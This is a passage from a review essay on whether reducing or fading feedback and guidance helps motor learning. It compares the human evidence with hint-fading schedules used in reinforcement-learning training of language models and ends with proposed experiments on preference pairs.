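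Some evidence supports the neglect mechanism. McKay describes experiments in which people learned more from frequent feedback if they had to estimate their own error before receiving it, which suggests that feedback does harm only when it replaces self-assessment. *Effect of Reduced Feedback Frequencies on Motor Learning* (Marco-Ahulló, Villarrasa-Sapiña and colleagues, 2024) describes a brain-imaging experiment by Ronsse and others. People who practiced with visual feedback showed increased activity in specific sensory areas, and traces of the increase remained when the feedback was absent. People who practiced with sound showed reduced activity, so dependence may vary with the type of feedback.

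The evidence for overcorrection is weaker. Most experiments average errors over blocks of trials, which hides how people respond to each piece of feedback. When Marschall and two other researchers analyzed individual trials in 1997, they could not confirm the hypothesis's assumptions about how learners process feedback.

### The early evidence

In the classic supporting study, published by Winstein and Schmidt in 1990, participants learned to produce a movement pattern with a lever. One group received knowledge of results after every trial, while the other received it after half the trials, on a faded schedule. Marschall and colleagues list 58 participants and an advantage of 0.67 standard deviations for the group with less feedback. If scores are normally distributed, the average person in that group did better than about 75% of the group with full feedback.

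The paper's first experiment was less favorable, and Marschall and colleagues cite it as a case where full feedback did not harm learning. The successful comparison changed both the amount of feedback and its timing, so it can't show which change helped.

*Effects of physical guidance and knowledge of results on motor learning* (Winstein, Pohl and Lewthwaite, 1994) tested both kinds of help at two frequencies. In Marschall and colleagues' figures for this experiment, people given less frequent help showed the predicted reversal, doing 1.20 standard deviations worse in practice but 0.82 better at retention. These figures come from only 20 people.

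A golf experiment by Goodwin and Meeuwsen (1995) found a similar reversal. People who received feedback on all 100 practice putts did best during practice. On both retention tests, the best group had received feedback only when a putt missed the target distance by more than 10%. This method, called bandwidth feedback, lets the coach speak less often without reducing what the learner knows, because silence means that the putt was good enough. The result may therefore be weak evidence about practicing with less information.

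Some early papers also claimed more than their data supported. Marschall and colleagues counted 23 results in a 1989 paper by Wulf and Schmidt, of which six were significant and only one confirmed the reversal, but Wulf and Schmidt treated that one result as general support for reducing feedback.

### Later experiments on frequency

Marco-Ahulló and colleagues had 60 young adults balance on a seesaw for twelve trials of 30 seconds. A screen showed each group how far they were from level on 0%, 33%, 67% or 100% of the trials. Only the 67% group balanced significantly better than before practice, both immediately afterwards and the next day. The 100% group got worse overnight.

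The researchers conclude that the results support the guidance hypothesis and that 67% is the best of the four frequencies. The groups changed differently over time, but no two groups differed significantly on any single test. One group's improvement can be statistically significant while a similar improvement in another group narrowly misses significance, so the experiment doesn't establish that 67% is better than 33% or 100%. No group got better at keeping level on a seesaw that tilted sideways.

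Fujii and colleagues found the opposite of what the hypothesis predicts. Twenty blindfolded people learned an unusual way of reaching, with the elbow out to the side as in a boxer's hook. A tone grew louder as their joint angles moved away from the target pattern. Ten people heard it on all 100 practice trials and ten on every other trial. The groups performed equally well during practice, but the full-feedback group was more accurate when tested without the tone, right after practice and the next day. Overcorrection should make movements more variable, but full feedback didn't significantly increase variability.

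The researchers suggest that less feedback helps with simple tasks and more feedback with complex ones. Wulf, Shea and Matschiner (1998), in *Frequent feedback enhances complex motor skill learning*, had already found an advantage for frequent feedback in slalom movements on a ski simulator. The suggestion is plausible, since beginners may be unable to interpret what they feel during a complicated movement. But it weakens the original hypothesis, which gives no reason for dependence on feedback to vary with the task. The use of sound may also have mattered.

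Research on children is no clearer. van der Veer, Verbecque and colleagues (2022), in *How can instructions and feedback with external focus be shaped*, reviewed 13 studies of everyday movement skills, eight of them on feedback frequency. Evidence on how frequency affects accuracy was mostly conflicting or absent. There was limited evidence that continuous feedback led to better-quality movements on later tests. All the studies were of low methodological quality.

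### Fading the feedback

*Augmented feedback for manual wheelchair propulsion technique training* (Yan and Archambault, 2021) compared full feedback with a faded schedule. Thirty adults who didn't use wheelchairs each made 18 runs along a virtual sidewalk in a simulator. One group saw feedback on their technique three times per run, or 54 times in total. The faded group saw it three times per run for the first six runs, once per run for the next six, and not at all for the last six, or 24 times in total. A third group received no feedback.

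The feedback covered how often people pushed and the angle through which the hand stayed on the wheel's rim. The recommended angle is 85° to 100°. After 48 hours, the average angle in the simulator had risen from 72° to 90° with full feedback and from 67° to 102° with faded feedback. The group without feedback didn't improve. The difference between full and faded feedback was not significant.

The faded group changed more but overshot the target. The share of its pushes within the recommended range rose from 8% to 31%, compared with 12% to 42% for full feedback. Yan and Archambault suggest that early feedback led people to increase the angle, and that they may have kept increasing it after the feedback that would have corrected them had stopped. On this account, fading can fail even if the learner isn't dependent on feedback, because the feedback ends before the learner has made every kind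 of mistake.

McKay tested fading on golf putting with 72 people, who putted from behind a screen and couldn't see where the ball stopped. One group received feedback on all 50 practice putts, and the other received it on half of them, on a faded schedule. The schedule had no significant effect on performance during practice, on retention the next day, or on putting to a more distant target.

None of these experiments separates the effect of fading feedback from the effect of reducing it. That requires two groups with the same amount of feedback, one faded and one evenly spaced. Chen's *High Contextual Interference and Reduced Frequency of Knowledge of Results (KR)* (2001) made this comparison using a task in which people timed a response to a moving stimulus. With feedback on 30% of trials, even spacing led to better retention than fading. Evenly spaced feedback on 30% of trials also led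 to better retention than evenly spaced feedback on 70%.

### Removing physical guidance

Physical guidance changes the movement being practiced. A golfer makes the same putt with or without feedback afterward, but a child whose hand is steered by an adult makes a different movement than they would alone and feels fewer errors. Dependence could therefore be a more serious problem with physical guidance than with feedback after the movement.

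*Effect of Physical Guidance on Learning a Tracking Task* (Nobari, Azimzadeh and colleagues, 2021) studied 25 boys with cerebral palsy affecting one side of the body. The boys used their less affected hand to move a loop around a square wire without touching it. Over eight sessions, a trainer guided the hand on 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the trials. The table shows average error scores.

| Trials with guidance | Before practice | After the last session | Four days later |
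|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 17.7 | 7.8 | 11.1 |
| 25% | 17.9 | 8.6 | 11.7 |
| 50% | 17.5 | 5.1 | 9.7 |
| 75% | 18.3 | 3.3 | 8.5 |
| 100% | 18.0 | 4.2 | 11.9 |

The boys who always had guidance made few errors at the end of practice but the most errors four days later. Their score worsened by 7.8 points, compared with 3.3 for boys who never had guidance. Dependence on guidance would produce this pattern. The boys who had guidance 75% of the time did best on the delayed test. They did significantly better than the 0%, 25% and 100% groups, but not significantly better than the 50% group.

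Nobari and colleagues take this as support for both the guidance hypothesis and the challenge point framework. But each group had only five boys, and the researchers urge great caution because they estimated only a 62% chance of detecting even a large effect. The trainer also kept the frequency constant throughout, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen if guidance decreased as the boys improved.

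Some devices withdraw help automatically by pushing the hand only when it strays too far from the path. In *It Pays to Go Off-Track*, a curve-tracing experiment, one group practiced with an error-reducing device of this kind and received help for 45% of each trial in the first quarter of practice and 43% in the last. A device that helps only when necessary therefore doesn't guarantee that the learner will need less help over time.

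### The meta-analyses

Because these experiments are small and inconsistent, combining them should give a better answer. *Meta-analysis of reduced relative feedback frequency effect on motor learning and performance* (McKay, Hussien and colleagues, 2021) is the largest attempt. It screened 1,662 articles and combined 75 experiments from 61 papers, with 2,228 participants. The experiments compared terminal feedback on every trial with feedback on fewer trials.

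Reducing the frequency had no significant effect during practice, on immediate retention tests or on delayed ones. The effect also didn't change significantly between practice and the delayed tests, so there was no evidence of a reversal. Results varied widely among experiments, but none of the characteristics the researchers tested explained the variation. They conclude that no robust evidence supports a principle that textbooks present as fundamental.

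They also found the experiments severely underpowered, meaning that they had little chance of detecting an effect that really exists. McKay (2023), in *On the reproducibility of power analyses in motor behavior research*, gives an estimated average of 27% for that chance, with substantial uncertainty. At that average, about three in four such experiments would miss a real benefit of reducing feedback.

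Low power also makes the significant results misleading. The experiments had about 30 participants on average. With 15 people in each of two groups, a difference must reach about 0.75 standard deviations to be significant. If the true effect is 0.2, every significant result in the same direction will exaggerate it more than threefold. Journals that prefer significant results will then publish mostly large effects.

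Marschall and colleagues' earlier meta-analysis of 40 studies shows how this can happen. On average, people with reduced feedback did 0.21 standard deviations worse in practice and 0.22 better on tests at least a day later. Both effects were significant and in the predicted directions, but adding two or three studies with no effect would have brought these averages below 0.2, the conventional threshold for a small effect.

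The researchers had good reason to think such studies existed, because many papers didn't report enough statistics to be included. They counted how many studies of each kind confirmed the hypothesis.

| Measured during | Included studies that confirmed it | Excluded studies that confirmed it |
|---|---|---|
| Practice | 14 of 25 | 4 of 43 |
| Retention within minutes | 11 of 22 | 2 of 28 |
| Retention after at least a day | 15 of 25 | 4 of 23 |

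Papers often omitted the numbers when a result wasn't significant, so the average came disproportionately from experiments with significant results. McKay analyzed a related practice, letting learners make choices such as when to receive feedback. After correction for this kind of selection, the average benefit fell from 0.43 to 0.13 standard deviations and was no longer significant.

Marschall and colleagues found the benefit of reduced feedback mainly in laboratory tasks (0.38 on the later test) and after more than 90 practice trials (0.55). They found no consistent pattern in sports tasks, where people can often see the result for themselves. These subgroups were small, and the reversal was clearer in the weaker studies than in the better ones. They suggest that unfamiliar test conditions explain the effect. If so, the advantage of reduced feedback should shrink as people get used to those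 conditions, but overall it was slightly larger after a day than after a few minutes.

The larger meta-analysis found no significant effect, but that doesn't rule one out. A smaller, pre-registered analysis, *Meta-analysis of reduced feedback frequency experiments fails to detect significant change*, covered 37 studies with 1,145 participants. It estimated an advantage for reduced feedback of 0.06 standard deviations on immediate tests and 0.21 on delayed ones. The estimates differ in the direction the guidance hypothesis predicts, but the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.47). A single experiment would need about 700 people for an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.21.

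An average near zero could also hide benefits in some tasks and harm in others. *Reducing Knowledge of Results about Relative versus Absolute Timing* cites earlier suggestions that less frequent feedback helps people learn the pattern of a movement but makes them worse at adjusting its overall speed or force. The larger analysis found no significant differences of this kind, but its low power and high uncertainty would make them hard to detect.

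The same uncertainty applies to Marschall and colleagues' inference that coaches don't need to give feedback after every trial, since reducing it appears to do no lasting harm. That may be true, but the inference relies on the absence of a clear difference, and underpowered experiments can miss harm as easily as benefit.

These meta-analyses mainly compare full with reduced feedback, so they also don't establish whether fading works better than spreading the same amount of feedback evenly. The larger one doesn't settle the question of physical guidance either, because it covers information given after a movement rather than help that changes the movement.

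## Withdrawing help from language models, and how far the human comparison holds

The closest machine counterpart to gradually withdrawing a learner's help comes from reinforcement learning on hard problems. When every attempt at a problem fails, an algorithm such as GRPO has no difference in reward to learn from. Developers can add a hint or part of a solution to the prompt so that some attempts succeed, then reduce this help as training continues. The model is finally tested without hints, much as people take a retention test without feedback.

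### Shortening a given solution

Li, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *QuestA*, trained Nemotron-1.5B, a small reasoning model, on hard mathematics problems. For the first 100 steps, each prompt included the first 50% of a written solution, and for the next 1,900, only the first 25%. Tested without hints on five sets of competition problems, the model averaged 63.3%, up from 53.1% before training. Keeping the 50% hints for all 2,000 steps gave 60.3%, and training on the same data without hints gave 60.4%.

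Constant hints were therefore no better than none, but the constant and reduced runs differed in more than their schedules. Li and colleagues kept a problem only if the model, given the hint, solved it in at most four of eight attempts. This left 1,853 problems at the 50% level and 10,653 at the 25% level, so the constant run had about a sixth as many problems to learn from. It also gave more help on average. A run with 25% hints throughout would have separated the effect of fading hints from the effect of giving less help.

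The 25% hints gave little help. Before training, the model failed all eight attempts at 3,812 of about 26,000 problems without hints, at 3,155 with 25% hints, and at 143 with 50% hints. The second stage was already close to unaided practice, which may be why a third stage without hints brought no further gain.

In *Placing Puzzle Pieces Where They Matter* (Fang, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a stronger model split each solution into steps and rated their importance, and the prompt included the most important steps as hints. As the learner practiced a problem, the hints were removed one at a time, starting with the least important. Nemotron-1.5B averaged 62.6% on six benchmarks with this schedule and 60.8% when the hints stayed. The choice of hints mattered more than their withdrawal, since using the first half of the solution as the hint gave an average of only 56.5%.

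### Why constant hints can do harm

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Teach to Learn*, looked for the cause of this dependence. In their method, when all eight attempts at a problem fail, the model reads the reference solution, writes hints for itself and tries again with them. The attempts with hints continued to provide a strong learning signal, but the parameter changes they produced were often nearly at right angles to those from unaided attempts. Training could therefore make the model better at using hints without making it better at solving problems alone. Using several hints per failed problem sped up early learning, but accuracy later fell. Using a single hint gave slower, steadier progress.

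Their remedy reduces the weight of attempts with hints as unaided attempts become informative. If $p$ is the number of problems on which every unaided attempt fails, divided by that number plus the number with mixed results, the weight is

$$h = \min(1,\; \kappa\,p^{5}),$$

where $\kappa$ sets the overall strength and both counts are smoothed over recent batches. With $\kappa = 1$, a fall in $p$ from 0.9 to 0.5 cuts the weight from 0.59 to 0.03. The table shows Qwen3-8B's average accuracy on nine mathematics benchmarks, tested without hints.

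| Weight on attempts with hints | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No hints in training | 47.6% |
| Constant | 45.0% |
| Falling linearly | 48.3% |
| Falling in preset stages | 51.3% |
| Falling as unaided attempts become informative | 53.8% |

In *Teach to Learn*, constant weighting of hints did worse than training without hints, as one would expect if the model had come to depend on them. But the paper gives a result for only one constant weight, and a smaller one might have avoided the harm. A linear decline barely beat training without hints, so reducing help isn't enough if the timing is wrong. *ADHint* (2025) also reports lower accuracy when a preset declining schedule replaces one that responds to difficulty.

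### AutoScaffold

*AutoScaffold* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) has a teacher model, GPT-5.5, set the schedule after reviewing the learner's records every ten training steps. For mathematics, the learner was Nemotron-1.5B, trained on the 12,506 problems from QuestA. The prompts initially included 50% or 25% of each solution. Between reviews, the learner made eight attempts at each of 2,560 problems.

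At the review after step 100, the learner had failed every attempt at 575 problems, succeeded every time at 156, and had mixed results on 1,829. The first two groups, 28.6% of the problems, gave no learning signal because all attempts at each problem had the same result, which is also why they can't yield preference pairs. The teacher then changed how much of the solution each prompt showed.

| Result of the eight attempts | Share of solution shown | Change |
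|---|---|---|
| All failed | 0–25% | +20 points |
| All failed | 26–49% | +10 points |
| Mixed, more than half successful | Above 0% | −5 points |
| All successful | Above 0% | −10 points |

The share never exceeded 50%, so the teacher couldn't lengthen the hint for the many failed problems already at that limit. It based the increases on the results of its earlier changes. After it raised the share from 25% to 45% or 50% for some failed problems, about 55% to 60% of them produced at least one success.

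To check for dependence, the teacher also receives the learner's results on 200 held-out problems without hints. If the learner did better with hints while its unaided score stalled, it would be learning to use the hints. The unaided score rose from 28.8% at step 80 to 38.3% at step 160, so there was no sign of dependence. Training without hints would probably have raised the score too, though.

The help didn't fade away. The average share of the solution shown rose from 28.7% to 33.7% over the first 100 steps and ended at 26.7%. Since at most 50% of any solution could be shown, more than half of the problems must still have had a hint at the end.

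After 350 steps, the learner averaged 62.4% on the same five test sets. Zhang and colleagues compare this with 61.1% for QuestA after 1,100 steps and 60.4% for training without hints after 2,000. But QuestA reached 63.3% after 2,000 steps, so AutoScaffold needed fewer training steps but did not reach a higher final score. The teacher also added general advice to about a fifth of the prompts, so it is hard to separate the effect of the hint schedule from the effect of the advice. On another model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, AutoScaffold scored 70.1% and training without hints scored 68.7%. The much simpler rule in *Self-Hinting Language Models Enhance Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which turns hints on only when all attempts at a problem get the same reward, scored 70.0%.

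A better test of constant help used ALFWorld, a text game about household tasks. The teacher wrote advice for each type of task, such as heating food in the microwave rather than on the stove, and the learner received it in at most half of its practice on that type. When tested without advice, the learner succeeded in 93.9% of games, compared with 86.7% after training with no advice and 86.0% after training with advice on every attempt. The last two scores differ by about one game in the 140-game test. As in many feedback experiments, the most successful condition both limited the help and varied it over time.

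Fixed advice from another source did worse still. Zhang and colleagues took the written ALFWorld instructions from *SKILL0* (Lu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) and left them unchanged throughout training, and the score fell to 78.6%. Lu and colleagues had removed the instructions in stages, keeping a file only while the learner did better with it than without it. Their 3B model then reached 87.9% without instructions, compared with 78.2% for similar training that had never used them. The two studies used different learners and training methods, so this isn't a direct test of withdrawal, but it suggests that instructions suited to one learner can hold back another.

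Zhang and colleagues isolated the value of revising advice by saving the learner at several points between steps 20 and 80 and training three copies from each point for 20 more steps. One copy received newly revised advice, one kept the old advice, and one had none. The copy with newly revised advice always did best.

The paper's mathematics covers only the learning signal while help is present. It implies that showing useful advice on every attempt would be best, which contradicts the ALFWorld result. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they don't model how improvement with help carries over to unaided performance.

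### Other ways to adjust the help

Hints have also reached the training of large production models. In the *ERNIE 5.0 Technical Report* (2026), on a model from the Chinese company Baidu, the share of the reasoning revealed after $t$ steps is

$$s_t = s_0\, e^{-\gamma t a},$$

where $a$ is the model's initial success rate on the problem. When $\gamma t = 5$, the hint has shrunk to 8% of its original length for a problem with an initial success rate of 50%, but only to 61% for one with a rate of 10%. Taken literally, the formula never shortens the hint for a problem that the model couldn't solve at the start, even if it learns to solve similar ones.

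Yue, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Prompts Are Equal*, rewrite the whole prompt. Their learners answer mathematics questions about images. A larger model reads the learner's attempts and the correct answer, then clarifies a condition or divides the task into steps without stating the answer. To find prompts that need rewriting, they compare the average reward $\bar r$ of the attempts with an average that favors the better ones:

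$$\hat{\mathcal{E}}(x) = \frac{\sum_i r_i\, e^{r_i/\beta}}{\sum_i e^{r_i/\beta}} - \bar r.$$

The result is zero when all attempts earn the same reward and positive otherwise, so the threshold of zero selects the prompts on which the attempts all fail or all succeed.

On one of the two training sets, MMK12, rewriting raised the test accuracy of a 2-billion-parameter model from 51.4% to 56.4%, and that of a 4-billion-parameter model from 68.1% to 71.2%. But in a shorter run with the smaller model, leaving out the uninformative prompts gave a 4.1-point advantage, so filtering may account for much of the gain. Yue and colleagues did not compare fading help with constant help.

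### On-policy distillation

A teacher can also help after the learner has made its own attempt. In on-policy distillation, the learner writes a response, and a stronger model gives a probability to each token in light of everything the learner has written so far. Song and Zheng (2026), in *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models*, describe a common score for each token:

$$s_t = \log\frac{\pi_T(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})},$$

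where $\pi_T$ is the teacher and $\pi_\theta$ the learner. If the learner gave a token a probability of 50% and the teacher gives it 5%, the score is −2.3 and training makes the token less likely.

The contexts here come from the learner, so they have almost no likelihood distance, but the behavior the teacher wants may be far from what the learner does. Other models' responses usually combine these two kinds of distance. The approach has roots in robotics and control. A learner that imitates an expert only in the expert's own situations doesn't learn to recover from its mistakes, and Song and Zheng cite a 2011 result that, in the worst case, the accumulated error grows with the square of the task's length. Asking the expert what to do in the learner's situations slows this growth, provided the expert knows how to recover.

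A distant target can still cause trouble. Suppose the learner gives four continuations, A to D, probabilities of 0.70, 0.20, 0.09 and 0.01, while the teacher gives D 0.90 and A only 0.05. The learner usually samples A and gets a negative score. As in the earlier example, lowering A's probability raises B's most and D's least, although D is the teacher's choice. If the teacher instead supplies its full distribution and training minimizes the forward KL divergence, each logit changes in proportion to the teacher's probability minus the learner's. D's logit then rises by 0.89 times the step size, even if the learner never samples D.

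The teacher also has to continue from mistakes it would not have made. Song and Zheng cite a mathematics experiment in which a teacher's accuracy fell as the learner's part of the solution grew longer. Their survey also covers work in which a stronger teacher produced a weaker student when the gap between them was large. Some methods start with openings written by the teacher and shorten them during training, which combines distillation with fading. Distillation of this kind produced the advantage on harder puzzles that Piskorz and colleagues found, though the advantage didn't reliably last.

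### The comparison with people, term by term

Functional difficulty corresponds fairly well to a model's success rate. Adding half a solution leaves the problem unchanged but makes it much easier for the learner, just as lower gravity made the virtual pole easier to balance. Researchers can measure a model's success rate before training on a problem, which avoids a major weakness of the challenge point framework. But the reasons for choosing medium difficulty differ. A person still learns from a failed attempt, whereas a model trained with GRPO learns nothing from a problem if all its attempts earn zero. A ready-made preference pair can teach the model something even about a problem it always fails. Success rate therefore limits which pairs a model can make for itself, but is a weaker guide to which supplied pairs will help.

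An off-policy response resembles a demonstration because someone else produced it. But a person watching a coach can ignore the coach's accent or build and adapt the movement to their own body, while fine-tuning adjusts the model toward every token of the response, including incidental habits such as the language of the reasoning. Fine-tuning is closer to physical guidance, because the model practices each next token from a correct beginning that someone else supplied and doesn't have to continue from its own errors. A DPO pair adds a rejected response, and the closest human equivalent would be learning to throw by watching two strangers throw and being told which throw was better.

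The match between feedback and preference labels is weaker. Knowledge of results is feedback on a movement the learner has just made. A preference label may compare two responses the learner has never produced, and it doesn't measure how good either one is. On-policy distillation is closer to a coach's feedback, because the teacher scores parts of the learner's own attempt.

Reducing the frequency of feedback also has no direct equivalent. A person can learn from how an unassisted throw feels, but in ordinary preference training an unlabeled response causes no update, so fewer labels mean less data. Hints come before the attempt and make the task easier, so shortening them is more like gradually increasing gravity in the cart-pole experiment than like fading feedback.

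A retention test for human learners removes the help and adds a delay. Evaluating a language model without hints only removes the help, since a stored model doesn't change with time. The nearest equivalent to a delay is further training on something else, which can erase earlier learning. Tests of preference-trained models normally leave out the labels and the other models' responses, so dependence is a concern mainly when training prompts contained something that later prompts lack. A milder form of dependence can arise when a model has practiced continuing other models' text but must then continue its own.

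The proposed mechanisms differ between people and models even where the results look alike. The guidance hypothesis holds that frequent feedback leads people to neglect their own senses, and coaches also have to keep learners attentive and motivated. Models have no attention or motivation to manage in that sense. *Teach to Learn* attributes models' dependence on hints to conflicting directions of parameter change, an explanation that requires neither.

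Human research gives little support for a schedule for training models. The largest meta-analysis of feedback found no reliable benefit from reducing it, and the evidence for fading in particular is even weaker. The argument for reducing hints therefore has to depend on the experiments with models.

The analogy can also support opposite predictions, depending on whether a stronger model's response counts as a difficult task or as help. Under the challenge point framework, a difficult task should be saved for a skilled learner. Under the guidance hypothesis, help should be given early and then withdrawn, which is also the order in the two-stage hypothesis of Sun and colleagues. Researchers would have to choose one interpretation before the experiment, because otherwise either result would appear to confirm the analogy.

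### Predictions to test on preference pairs

The most useful prediction to test is that fading helps even when the total amount of help stays the same. Researchers could test this with InCo-DPO, which uses openings from a stronger model. One set of runs could shorten the openings steadily from ten tokens to none, a second could keep them at five, a third could lengthen them from none to ten, and a fourth could use no openings. All the runs should refresh their responses equally often, have matched pair gaps, and keep the learning rate constant so that later pairs don't count for less. Every model should then be tested without openings. Shortening should beat both the constant and the lengthening schedule if help works best early, while these three schedules should do equally well if only the amount matters.

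The challenge point framework also predicts that the best problems become harder as the learner improves. To test this, researchers could take an early and a late checkpoint of the same model, estimate each one's success rate on many problems, and sort the problems into bands by success rate. They would then train each checkpoint on the same number of its own correct and incorrect pairs from each band, because medium problems would otherwise supply the most pairs. The prediction is supported if the late checkpoint learns most from harder problems than the early one does, and fails if both learn most from the same problems.

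Research on motor learning also predicts that the practice with the best immediate results may not produce the best retention. To test this, researchers could train some copies of a model on near pairs and others on far pairs until all reach the same score on the target task. They could then give every copy identical training on an unrelated task and retest them on the target task. A difference in the retest scores would show that the source of the pairs affects how well the learning lasts. Each of these experiments needs several runs with different random seeds and a main outcome chosen in advance.
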